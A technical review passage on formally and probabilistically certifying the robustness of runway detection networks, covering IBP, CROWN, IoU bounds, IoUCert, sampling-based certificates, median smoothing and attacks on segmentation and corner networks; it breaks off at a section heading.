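
lower end = max(0, *c*′ − *r*′), upper end = max(0, *c*′ + *r*′)

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes little more computation than running the network twice. But it treats every interval as independent of the others, even when they depend on the same pixels. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) names this as the reason IBP often gives very loose bounds.

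Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(*z*) − *z*/2, where *z* can be anything from −1 to 1. The result is always between 0 and 0.5. IBP gives ReLU(*z*) the interval from 0 to 1 and *z*/2 the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, then subtracts them to get −0.5 to 1.5. The upper end would require *z* to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

**CROWN** avoids much of this by keeping track of formulas instead of numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but if its input *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, two straight lines enclose it:

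α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), with α between 0 and 1

In the example, the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. Subtracting *z*/2 cancels *z* and leaves 0.5, the true maximum. With α set to 0 or 1, the lower line gives −0.5, which is below the true minimum of 0. CROWN's range is therefore half as wide as IBP's but twice as wide as the true range.

CROWN starts from a box coordinate and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear formula in the pixels, *a*·*x* + *k*, that the coordinate can never exceed. The largest value of this formula within an ℓ∞ budget is

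*a*·*x* + *k* + ε Σ|*a*ⱼ|

This is FGSM's calculation for a linear function, but here it gives an upper bound on the coordinate that holds for every perturbation. A second formula gives the lower bound.

Even a tiny ε can matter because the last term of the sum adds up the effects of changing 196,608 values. With ε = 0.0004, noise could move the computed edge by 2 pixels if the average |*a*ⱼ| were about 0.025, meaning that raising one colour value from 0 to 1 would move the edge by only a fortieth of a pixel on average.

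CROWN's two lines around a ReLU depend on *l* and *u*, the bounds on that ReLU's input, which CROWN computes with another backward substitution from that layer. **CROWN-IBP** saves time by taking *l* and *u* from IBP and doing the backward substitution only for the final coordinates. IBP's looser values put the lines further from the ReLU, so the final bounds are usually looser than CROWN's but tighter than IBP's.

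### Step two: how low the overlap can fall

Step one produces an interval for each edge of the box, and step two finds the lowest IoU these intervals allow. The simplest method, which Cohen and colleagues use as their baseline, applies interval arithmetic to every operation in the IoU formula.

Suppose a true box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 800 pixels, and each predicted edge can be up to 2 pixels either side of the true one. The predicted box can then be as small as 36×16 = 576 pixels or as large as 44×24 = 1,056, and its intersection with the true box is between 576 and 800 pixels. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the intersection, so interval arithmetic gives it a maximum of 800 + 1,056 − 576 = 1,280. The lowest IoU is therefore 576/1,280 = 0.45, and the proof fails.

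No real box has an IoU of 0.45 here, because the calculation combines the smallest intersection, from a box whose edges have all moved inward, with the largest predicted area, from a box whose edges have all moved outward. The same arithmetic gives a highest IoU of 800/576, or 1.39, although an IoU can never exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues derive the exact bound from how IoU changes when one edge moves and the other three stay fixed. IoU rises as the edge approaches its true position and falls once the edge has passed it, so the lowest value is at one end of the edge's interval. Since this holds for all four edges, the worst box must be one of the 2⁴ = 16 boxes whose edges are all at the ends of their intervals.

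For the 40×20 runway, the worst of the 16 boxes has every edge 2 pixels inside the true box. Its IoU is 576/800 = 0.72. Moving every edge outward gives 800/1,056, or 0.76, and shifting the whole box by 2 pixels in both directions gives 0.75. Both methods start from the same edge intervals, but the exact bound certifies this image and interval arithmetic doesn't.

If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could end up past the right edge, Cohen and colleagues set the lowest IoU to 0. They find the highest IoU more easily, by placing each edge as close to its true position as its interval allows.

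Other groups calculate the overlap differently. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, build the IoU calculation into the network as an extra layer. Brückner and colleagues write that this approach's bounds on the maximum, minimum and division operations are loose. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives formulas for the lowest IoU when the predicted and true boxes share one corner and the error in the opposite corner is limited. If the predicted box is narrower and shorter than the true one, the lowest IoU is again the smallest possible predicted area divided by the true area.

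### How many runway images the method certified

Cohen and colleagues took synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport from LARD v1 and shrank them to 256×256 pixels. They report true box sizes of 70 to 706 pixels, which must be areas because the images are only 256 pixels wide. The 40×20 runway in the example has an area of 800 pixels, so it is slightly larger than any in the test.

The preprint tests three kinds of change to an image. Noise can alter each pixel value independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same amount to every value, and a contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor. The preprint gives this factor as α, but multiplying an image by 0.01 would turn it almost black, so the factor is presumably 1 plus or minus α.

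The table shows certified box accuracy in percent. "Exact" and "arithmetic" refer to the two ways of bounding the IoU.

| Change | Size | In grey levels | CROWN-IBP, exact | CROWN, arithmetic | CROWN, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
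| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | up to 2.6 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | 0.02 | up to 5.1 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 0.03 | up to 7.7 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

Both steps need tight bounds. At the smallest noise budget, replacing interval arithmetic with the exact bound raised CROWN's certified share from 25.0% to 97.2%. Replacing CROWN with CROWN-IBP, still with the exact bound, lowered the share to 8.3%. Plain IBP certified nothing, and neither did CROWN-IBP with interval arithmetic. The exact bound takes longer to compute than interval arithmetic, but the time is negligible compared with step one, so there is no practical reason to use the looser bound with this network.

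The method certified every image at a noise level of 0.0002 but none at 0.001, which is only a quarter of a grey level. The network was least stable far from the runway.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a network that finds handwritten digits on a black background. For that network, CROWN with the exact bound certified all images at a noise budget of 0.0002, 66.6% at 0.0004 and 7.7% at 0.0006. The runway network had much higher certified rates at the two larger budgets, even though its images have about 24 times as many values. A larger input therefore doesn't necessarily mean weaker guarantees.

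The network tolerates brightness changes roughly ten times as large as the noise it tolerates. *Robustness assessment of a runway object classifier* (2024) also found a different network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Any network is at least as robust to a brightness change as to noise of the same size, because adding 0.0004 to every value is one of the changes that a noise budget of 0.0004 allows. Only the size of the gap is therefore informative. The gap is probably this large because a brightness change raises all the pixels together, so their effects on an edge partly cancel, while the worst-case noise can raise some pixels and lower others.

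Proofs are also less useful for brightness changes, because a single number describes the whole change and ordinary tests can cover it. If every pixel brightens by the same whole number of grey levels, a limit of 0.008 allows only two new images, and testers can run the network on both.

### The missing images

Cohen and colleagues say they selected 40 runway images, but their percentages don't fit that number, because every share of 40 images would be a multiple of 2.5%. The noise and brightness results fit 36 images instead. For noise, the certified shares correspond to 35, 27 and 10 of 36 images. The contrast results fit 97 images, with 80, 57 and 37 certified.

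The preprint explains neither number. Perhaps Cohen and colleagues left out four images on which the box was wrong even without perturbation. Counting those as failures would lower the noise results to 87.5%, 67.5% and 25.0%. But that omission wouldn't explain the 97 contrast images, or why the digit results fit totals of 39 images for noise and 35 for contrast when the preprint again gives 40.

The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between the exact bound and interval arithmetic, because the gaps are large and both results in each pair are consistent with the same number of images. But it means the contrast results come from a different set of images than the other two. One image accounts for 2.8 percentage points in the noise results, so small differences there are not meaningful.

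### Images that are neither certified nor broken

At a noise budget of 0.0008, 26 of the 36 images have no certificate, though they may still withstand any attack within that budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that an image is stable if the lowest IoU over the edge intervals is at least 0.5, but a stable image can also fall below that threshold.

The proof can fail on a stable image because CROWN's intervals can be too wide. It can also fail because of step two, whose bound is exact for the intervals it receives but treats the four edges as independent. The network may not be able to move them independently. Suppose each edge of the 40×20 box can move by 4 pixels. The worst of the 16 boxes is then 32×12 pixels, with an IoU of 0.48, and the proof fails. If the network can only shift the box as a whole, by up to 4 pixels in each direction, the IoU never falls below 0.56 and the image is stable.

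The preprint reports no attacks on the 26 uncertified images. Running PGD on them would have taken little compute and separated the images that definitely fail from those that remain undecided. Without that, the network's true score at this budget could be anywhere from 27.8% to 100%. A verifier can also divide an undecided problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately, as Brückner and colleagues do for SSD and YOLO.

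Training can also tighten the bounds. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) used IBP while training classifiers, so the networks adapted to keep its simple intervals from becoming too loose. At a budget of 8 grey levels, 67.96% of small test photographs were misclassified or uncertified, so about 32% were both correct and certified. That budget is nearly 80 times the smallest one in the runway table, at which IBP certified nothing. Classifying a small photograph is a different task from locating a runway, but the result suggests that IBP failed on the runway network partly because of how the network was trained. Cohen and colleagues propose such training as future work and point out that their IoU bound is fast enough to use in it.

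### How far the proofs reach

ONERA's *Formal verification of high-dimensional Machine Learning (ML)* (2024), an internship notice from the same line of research, describes the goal as a system that locates the runway accurately regardless of the input image. The Reykjavík proofs are much narrower, since each covers only one image and its close neighbours. The 35 certified images therefore provide no guarantee for any image outside those neighbourhoods. The system also could not compute such a proof in flight, because the proof requires the true box.

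Cohen and colleagues call the network a toy model. They do not report its accuracy at other airports, or whether it was trained on the Reykjavík images, as the digit network was on the digit images. A network that has to recognise only one airport could be much easier to certify than one that works anywhere.

The noise budgets are also below one grey level, so the noise proofs cover no altered 8-bit image at 256×256 pixels. They do cover some changes to the full-size LARD v1 image. Each pixel of the small image corresponds to about 99 original pixels. If the software averages these without rounding, about ten of them could each change by one grey level in the same direction without exceeding a budget of 0.0004. Ordinary camera noise could still exceed it. Averaging would reduce random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to about 0.1 grey levels, and nearly a third of the values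 would still lie outside the budget.

These proofs also don't cover attacks like those of Lébé and colleagues on SSD and FCOS, which have an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. An attacker can put the whole ℓ2 budget into a single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 0.0004 guarantees protection only up to an ℓ2 size of 0.0004, which is 2,500 times smaller than the budget of those attacks.

The IoU requirement may be too weak for a landing system. The worst box in the 40×20 example passes with an IoU of 0.72, but it cuts off all four corners of the runway and would fail the stricter test that Zouzou and colleagues use. The edge intervals from step one are enough to check whether the box always contains the whole runway, which it does if no interval reaches inside the true box.

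Adding a margin to the predicted box could satisfy both requirements. If the system in the example enlarged every predicted box by 2 pixels on each side, the edges would always be between 0 and 4 pixels outside the true box. The box would then contain the whole runway under every allowed perturbation, and its lowest IoU would be 800/(48×28), or about 0.60, which is above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, and the margin would have to be larger on images where the network's box is inaccurate even without a perturbation.

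## Verifying and certifying SSD and YOLO runway detectors

The network that Cohen and colleagues verified outputs the coordinates of one box. SSD and YOLO, which most runway researchers use, output many candidate boxes and then choose among them. In March 2026, Brückner and colleagues published IoUCert, a verification method for such detectors, and applied it to one SSD and two YOLOv3 models trained on LARD v1.

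### Why candidate boxes make a proof harder

Even the small YOLOv3 that Brückner and colleagues trained for 128×128-pixel images has 240 candidate boxes, three at each position of an 8×8 grid and a 4×4 grid. For each candidate, the network outputs a confidence score and four offsets, which shift and resize an anchor box. In SSD, the horizontal centre and the width of the resulting box are

centre = *a* + *v*₁ · *o*₁ · *w*

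width = *w* · exp(*v*₂ · *o*₂)

Here *a* and *w* are the anchor's centre and width, *o*₁ and *o*₂ are two of the offsets, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are constants, usually 0.1 and 0.2. The vertical formulas have the same form. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 also pass the centre offset through the logistic function, and YOLOv3 replaces the exponential with the square of a logistic function. CROWN, the tightest of the bounding methods that Cohen and colleagues compared, would have to enclose each of these curves between straight lines, and each enclosure loosens the final bounds.

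Ranking boxes by confidence also makes verification harder, because a proof has to cover every box that could rank first under some allowed perturbation, including boxes the detector does not return for the clean image.

### Bounding the overlap from the offsets

IoUCert computes a lowest and highest value for each offset, much as Cohen and colleagues did for each box edge. The exponential and logistic functions always increase, so the ends of an offset's interval give the exact smallest and largest centre position or width. IoUCert therefore doesn't need to bound these functions with straight lines.

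A verifier would normally turn these ranges into a range for each edge next, but this loses information. Suppose the anchor and the true runway box are both 40 pixels wide and 20 high, the centre offsets range from −1 to 1, and the size offsets range from −0.5 to 0.5. In SSD, the predicted box can then shift by up to 4 pixels horizontally and 2 vertically, and it can be about 36 to 44 pixels wide and 18 to 22 high. Each side edge can move by up to 6 pixels, and the top and bottom edges by up to 3. If the verifier treats the edges as independent, it has to allow for a box of 28×14 pixels, which has an IoU of 0.49 with the true box, so the proof fails at the usual threshold of 0.5.

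That box is impossible, because the width never falls below 36. Brückner and colleagues avoid the problem with a change of variables. They search over the edge positions, as Cohen and colleagues do, but keep the limits on centre and size as conditions on pairs of edges. With *l* and *r* for the left and right edges, the conditions are

2 · lowest centre ≤ *l* + *r* ≤ 2 · highest centre

smallest width ≤ *r* − *l* ≤ largest width

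On a graph of *r* against *l*, these limits enclose a rectangle turned by 45 degrees. Brückner and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest IoU must occur at one of 13 points for each direction. Four are the rectangle's corners. Up to eight more are where the rectangle's sides meet a line on which one predicted edge matches the true edge, and the last is where both edges match. Combining the 13 horizontal points with the 13 vertical ones gives 13² = 169 boxes. The program discards any that violate the limits, computes the IoU of the rest and keeps the smallest and largest values.

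In the example, the worst allowed box is 36×18 pixels, shifted 4 pixels horizontally and 2 vertically. Its IoU is 0.66, so the proof succeeds.

YOLOv3 also required a change inside the network. The network uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero. A verifier needs a straight line below this function, and an earlier method always used the line with the smaller slope. Brückner and colleagues choose the slope according to the input range. For inputs from −2 to 5, using a slope of 1 instead of 0.1 reduces the area between the upper and lower lines from 15.75 to 6.3.

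### From bounds to a verdict

After bounding every confidence score, IoUCert finds the highest lower bound and keeps each box whose upper bound exceeds it. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could rank first. A third box that never scores above 0.6 can't rank first, so its position doesn't matter.

There are three possible verdicts:

- **Robust:** every remaining candidate is certain to have an IoU of at least 0.5, and the top confidence score is certain to stay above the detection threshold.
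- **Not robust:** no candidate can reach the required IoU, or the top score is certain to fall below the threshold.
- **Unknown:** the bounds are too wide to decide.

With several object classes, the candidates must also agree on the correct class. This condition has no effect when runway is the only class.

An unknown verdict is rarely final, because IoUCert runs inside Venus, an existing verification program that divides an undecided problem into smaller ones. For a brightness change, for example, a verifier can halve the range of allowed changes and compute separate, narrower bounds for each half. The image is robust if and only if every piece is. With unlimited time, this would decide every image, but Brückner and colleagues stopped after 30 minutes per image.

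Dividing the problem into pieces matters more than tightening the IoU bound. On the SSD, with a brightness budget of 0.02, IoUCert's ranges for IoU were at least 50% narrower than those of Cohen and colleagues' method, which Brückner and colleagues rebuilt in the same program. But the verifier still examined 370 pieces for the 50 test images, compared with 378 for the older method, and both took about 114 seconds per image. In all their comparisons, the tighter bound changed the average run time by about 5% at most, in either direction. It settles some pieces earlier but takes longer to compute. A better IoU bound made a large difference for the four-coordinate network, but the method used there could not divide a problem when its first attempt failed.

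### What IoUCert proved and refuted

Brückner and colleagues tested each detector on 50 randomly chosen single-object images that it handled correctly before they were altered. The SSD has 11.3 million weights and takes 128×128-pixel images. The two YOLOv3 models have 8.7 million weights each; one takes 64×64-pixel images and the other 128×128. The fourth detector, a small YOLOv2 from a verification competition, detects everyday objects from Pascal VOC and was not trained on any runway dataset.

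The table shows the percentage of images certified at each budget, with the mean run time in seconds in parentheses. The program refuted the remaining images, except for three SSD images (6%) at a brightness budget of 0.5, on which it ran out of time.

| Detector | Change | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, LARD | Brightness | 96 (29) | 90 (405) | 80 (731) | 18 (458) | 0 (222) | 0 (11) | 0 (6) |
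| SSD, LARD | Contrast | 98 (24) | 94 (171) | 84 (359) | 60 (886) | 28 (743) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) |
| YOLOv3, LARD, 64×64 | Brightness | 100 (3) | 100 (10) | 100 (20) | 100 (56) | 94 (90) | 72 (106) | 56 (104) |
| YOLOv3, LARD, 64×64 | Contrast | 100 (3) | 100 (8) | 100 (16) | 100 (39) | 98 (59) | 98 (115) | 0 (44) |
| YOLOv3, LARD, 64×64 | Horizontal blur | 100 (3) | 100 (3) | 100 (4) | 100 (17) | 100 (32) | 98 (69) | 90 (91) |
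| YOLOv3, LARD, 128×128 | Brightness | 100 (10) | 100 (108) | 100 (191) | 84 (381) | 80 (593) | 46 (535) | 24 (304) |
| YOLOv3, LARD, 128×128 | Contrast | 100 (10) | 100 (101) | 100 (168) | 86 (350) | 80 (429) | 70 (571) | 0 (136) |
| YOLOv3, LARD, 128×128 | Horizontal blur | 100 (7) | 100 (8) | 100 (11) | 100 (75) | 100 (153) | 100 (320) | 98 (433) |
| YOLOv2, Pascal VOC | Brightness | 100 (4) | 100 (13) | 94 (24) | 56 (39) | 8 (10) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
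| YOLOv2, Pascal VOC | Contrast | 100 (3) | 100 (5) | 100 (9) | 96 (33) | 72 (36) | 0 (3) | 0 (2) |

The blur simulates camera movement with a filter five pixels wide. Brückner and colleagues also tested it at 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and the certified share was at least 86% for both YOLOv3 models.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. At this budget, IoUCert certified every image for both YOLOv3 models, while Cohen and colleagues certified 66.7% of their images at two grey levels. The networks and images differ, but the ability to divide the problem probably explains much of the gap.

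Verification leaves almost no brightness or contrast cases undecided, so these results are more informative about the detectors than most certified scores are. The SSD definitely fails on two of its 50 images when their overall brightness changes by less than three grey levels. Its boxes on those two images may have barely passed before the change, since a clean IoU of 0.51 counts as correct.

SSD was also much less robust than YOLOv3 at the same resolution. With a brightness budget of 0.3, 18% of SSD's images were robust, compared with 84% of YOLOv3's. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the architecture may not be the cause. Brückner and colleagues trained the YOLOv3 model for up to 2,000 epochs and tuned its data augmentation, and each detector had its own set of 50 images.

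The 64×64 YOLOv3 looks more robust than the 128×128 one, although it is less accurate, with an mAP@50 of 86.59% against 98.78%. This comparison is not fair either, because Brückner and colleagues cropped the images for the smaller network so that every runway was at least 10 pixels in size, which may have removed the hardest cases.

With only 50 images, the true failure rate could still be about 6% even if every image is certified. But at 731 seconds per image, checking SSD on all of the roughly 52,000 test images in LARD v2 would take 440 days on the same computer.

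On one unchanged image, a YOLOv3 model's box had an IoU of 0.89 with the true runway box, but on a changed version that the verifier found, the IoU was 0.11. If the two boxes were the same size, they would share only about a fifth of their area. Brückner and colleagues print both images but do not specify the kind or size of the change. The changed image still clearly shows the runway, and a failed proof alone could not have provided such an example of the detector failing.

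### Conditions attached to the proofs

Brückner and colleagues replaced the detectors' max pooling with average pooling to make verification feasible. SSD and YOLOv3 normally shrink their feature grids with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. A perturbation can change which value is largest, so the verifier has to bound the result with linear functions or consider each case. Average pooling is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly.

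They trained one 64×64 YOLOv3 with max pooling and another with average pooling. The max-pooling model was barely more accurate, with an mAP@50 of 86.88% against 86.59%, but much harder to verify. At a contrast budget of 0.3, the verifier certified every image for the average-pooling model in 39 seconds on average. For the max-pooling model, it certified 12% and ran out of time on the other 88%. A developer who is willing to train a new detector therefore loses little accuracy by using average pooling, but the proofs do not apply to existing detectors.

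The results at large budgets also need careful interpretation. At a contrast budget of 1.0, the multiplying factor can presumably reach zero, which makes the image black, so every detector fails as expected. A brightness increase of 1.0 should similarly make every image white, yet the 64×64 YOLOv3 passed on 56% of images at that budget. The verifier probably let pixel values rise above 1, which preserves the difference between runway and grass. A real camera would cut the values off at white and lose that difference, so the brightness results probably overstate robustness to overexposure.

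As with Cohen and colleagues' network, ordinary tests could cover every brightness change of a whole number of grey levels. At a budget of 0.1, this takes only 50 versions of each image. The proof also covers the values in between, which matter if the software resizes the image without rounding. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) propose an intermediate step, a systematic search over rotation and contrast for the worst position error.

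Brückner and colleagues did not test noise that changes each pixel separately, which is the most important limitation for adversarial attacks. Brightness and contrast each depend on one number, whereas a 128×128 colour image has 49,152 values that an attacker could change independently. Halving the range of every value once would produce 2⁴⁹¹⁵² pieces. IoUCert accepts such perturbations in principle, and verifiers can also divide a problem by the behaviour of individual neurons, but the results do not show that verification against this noise would work on a runway detector. A certificate for brightness does not protect against the white-box attacks that reduced Lébé and colleagues' SSD to 1.6%.

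IoUCert also assumes that the detector returns only its highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality when an image has one object, because non-maximum suppression always keeps that box. But suppression can keep other boxes too. A detector could find the real runway with a confidence of 0.9 and report a false one in a field with 0.8, and IoUCert would still certify it as robust. The proofs therefore rule out a missed or badly misplaced runway, but not additional false detections.

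Brückner and colleagues leave images with several runways for future work, and LARD v2 has many of them. The method also does not cover newer YOLO versions that use attention layers or no anchors, such as the YOLOv8 that Bougacha and colleagues trained.

### Training a detector for its own proof

A developer can train the detector so that simple interval bounds are enough to verify it, as Gowal did with classifiers, instead of improving the verifier. Each training step computes the range of outputs that the perturbation budget allows and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case. For a classifier, the worst case is the smallest possible lead of the correct class's score over each of the others, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* explains. A detector must also keep its bounding boxes in place under perturbation.

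Nirala and Sarkar (2025) applied this idea to runways in *Towards Certified Object Detectors*. According to a short description by Lébé and colleagues, they modified YOLOv2 and trained and certified it with interval bounds, using 128×128-pixel crops from LARD. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget, so every pixel value could change independently up to a fixed limit. This makes their work closer to a defence against digital attacks than the brightness and contrast proofs are.

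Lébé and colleagues describe the result second-hand and give neither the clean score nor the certified one. Both are needed to judge it, because a network that ignores most of its input is easy to certify but useless for landing.

A network that receives a crop around the runway has an easier task than one that searches the whole image, and a proof for the crop does not show that the system would have cropped the right part of the image.

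Brückner and colleagues count Nirala and Sarkar's work among methods tested on toy models, and say that it doesn't scale to realistic detectors. Their criticism applies to the size and structure of the network, but they don't report a result for independent pixel changes on a larger one. IoUCert therefore covers more realistic detectors, while Nirala and Sarkar cover more relevant perturbations.

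### Guarantees for most perturbations

A sound verifier never certifies an image on which an allowed perturbation could make the detector fail. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, give up this property to handle full-size detectors. They show, with 98% confidence, that an object remains detected under at least 98% of random perturbations within a set limit. They tested the method on COCO, a standard detection dataset of everyday photographs, not on runway images.

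The method has three steps. In step one, it runs the detector on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image and records how far each output moves. It then runs 5,000 new copies and enlarges all the recorded ranges by one common factor until they contain the new outputs too. Because only this single factor has to fit the new copies, the number of copies required does not grow with the number of outputs. To ensure that the ranges cover a share 1 − α of perturbations with confidence 1 − β, the method needs about

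*N* ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

copies. With α and β both at 0.0099, this is just over 2,000, so 5,000 is more than enough.

In step two, the method checks non-maximum suppression, which IoUCert leaves out. It looks for a candidate box that has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the object for all outputs in the ranges. It must also show that no more confident but badly placed box could suppress this one. An optimisation program solves this exactly.

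If the check fails, the method takes the output that caused the failure and uses 2,000 further samples to estimate how close the detector ever comes to producing it. If the detector does not come close, step three removes the region around that output and repeats the check. Each image takes 37,000 runs of the detector. Two comparable sampling methods would need over 11 million and over 100 million runs for the same guarantee.

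Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 images with more than 520 objects, with ℓ∞ budgets of one and two grey levels. They checked the certificates with a million random perturbations, and between 98.6% and 100% of the certified detections survived them all. The method also certified most of the detections that survived, at least 94.8% at one grey level and at least 85.2% at two.

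This is useful evidence about sensor noise but very weak evidence about attacks, because random changes mostly cancel while an attacker's changes add up. If an output depends on the sum of all 1,228,800 values in a 640×640 colour image, with weights of equal size, the typical effect of uniform noise is about 1,900 times smaller than the attacker's. Even 1% of the attacker's effect would be 19 standard deviations from the average, too far for random noise to reach in 37,000 samples or even a million.

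Liu and colleagues' own comparison with PGD supports the same conclusion. When the required IoU was 0.5, the lowest IoU that their method guaranteed differed from the lowest that PGD found by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. They report only the size of the difference, so it is unclear which value was usually lower. In either case, the guarantee is a poor estimate of what an attacker can do.

### Median smoothing

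A third approach covers attackers but changes the detector. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image (2,000 in their experiments), run the detector on each and return the median of every box coordinate. The method needs only the detector's outputs, so it works with any type of detector, and it requires no retraining.

A median is hard to shift because a few extreme values barely affect it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can at most move the median coordinate to where one of two percentiles was before the attack:

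lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge of the runway box falls between pixels 98 and 103 in the middle 85% of the noisy copies, no attack within the budget can move the median edge outside that range. Chiang and colleagues compute this range for all four edges and take the worst of the same 16 boxes that Cohen and colleagues later used.

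Detectors return varying numbers of boxes in no fixed order, so the method also has to match boxes between copies. It groups them by class or by area of the image, then sorts them by position or confidence. It fills in any missing boxes with infinity. In the example, if the detector missed the runway in more than 7.5% of the copies, the upper bound would be infinite and there would be no certificate.

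The only uncertainty in this method comes from estimating percentiles with a limited number of copies. The guarantee covers every perturbation in the budget, including the worst one, whereas Liu and colleagues' guarantee leaves out up to 2% of random perturbations without identifying them.

A YOLOv3 with median smoothing had an average precision of 32.0% on COCO, but its certified average precision was only 4.2%. In flight, median smoothing would require 12,000 detector runs per second for a camera that takes six images per second. IoUCert and the method of Liu and colleagues also take a lot of computation, but a developer can do it before the flight.

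The noise would be a bigger problem for small runways. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, far more than the difference between many distant runways and the grass around them. Chiang and colleagues remove most of the noise before passing the image to the detector, but denoising could blur a runway only a few pixels wide. With this noise and Lébé and colleagues' budget of 1.0, only about one copy in 32,000 would exceed the relevant percentile, so 2,000 copies would be too few to estimate it. Adding more noise would fix this but hide the runway further.

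### What each side objects to

Liu and colleagues argue that formal verification cannot handle practical detectors. They estimate that even basic bound propagation for a YOLO model with 640×640-pixel images could take more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, and they say existing tools can handle only two or three convolutional layers and as many linear ones. IoUCert has since handled detectors with many more layers, but its largest images have only 1/25 as many pixels as a 640×640 image, so the objection about image size still holds.

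Brückner and colleagues reply that the probabilistic certificates are unsound, even for small models. Liu and colleagues' data support this in the strict sense, since up to 3% of the detections that failed under at least one of the million random perturbations had a certificate. This is compatible with the certificates' guarantee, which allows some perturbations to succeed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an assumed distribution of perturbations. An attacker does not draw from such a distribution, so Brückner and colleagues have the better argument for digital attacks.

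Liu and colleagues object that median smoothing certifies a modified detector, not the original. This is a serious drawback for someone assessing a detector already in use. It matters less to a developer who can install the smoothed version. The main obstacles for that developer are the computation needed to run it and the loss of accuracy.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create expectations that are themselves a security risk. For example, a buyer who learns that a runway detector is certified on 100% of images at a budget of 0.1 could think it is protected against any change of 25 grey levels, even though the proof covers only images that become uniformly brighter or darker.

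## Attacks and proofs for runway segmentation and corner networks

An attacker could target the network in the second stage of a landing system, which finds the runway's outline or corners. Proofs about bounding boxes do not cover this stage.

The usual attack on a segmentation network raises the average loss over all *N* pixels:

L = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the network gives to the correct label of pixel *i*. PGD can increase this loss, but the average gives every pixel the same weight. A runway 60 pixels wide and 20 high fills about 0.11% of a 1024×1024 image. If an attack erases the whole runway and changes nothing else, 99.89% of the pixels still have the correct label. An attack that mislabels 5% of the pixels, all in a distant field, looks far worse by this measure but may not affect the landing.

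Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* that an attack can make a network misclassify almost all pixels of one chosen class while leaving its output for the rest of the image nearly unchanged.

Many corner networks output a heatmap, or grid of scores, for each corner and predict that the corner is at the position with the highest score. A small change in the scores can therefore make the prediction jump to a distant position. If the true corner scores 0.50 and a spot on a taxiway scores 0.49, a small perturbation can reverse their order and move the predicted corner to the taxiway. The attacker only needs to raise the score of one wrong position above that of the right one.

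### What a wrong corner does to the position

The third stage estimates the pose from which the runway's corners would appear closest to where the network predicted them. Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for checking the fit. The check uses the residual, which is the mismatch between the network's corners and those of the best-fitting pose. A large residual means at least one corner is probably wrong.

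Some errors leave no residual because a different pose fits them exactly. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate how far off the position could be without the check detecting it. For each corner, they find the direction of error that shifts the position most relative to the residual it produces, then the largest error in that direction that the check could plausibly miss. They add an allowance for ordinary noise to get a bound on the position error.

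One simulation used a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from 1 kilometre away, with corner errors of about one pixel. The bound on the error along the approach was over 400 metres using four corners. It fell to about 32 metres using 20 points along the runway's edges. At 2 kilometres, knowing the aircraft's orientation from other sensors lowered the four-corner bound from over 700 metres to under 140.

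An attacker could exceed these bounds. With four corners, the method accounts for only one faulty corner at a time, and it assumes that faults are independent and affect each corner once in 10,000 images. A perturbation could move all four predicted corners to where they would appear from another position, which would leave no residual. It is unknown whether a small perturbation can make a real runway network place all four corners that precisely.

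### Boeing's corner network

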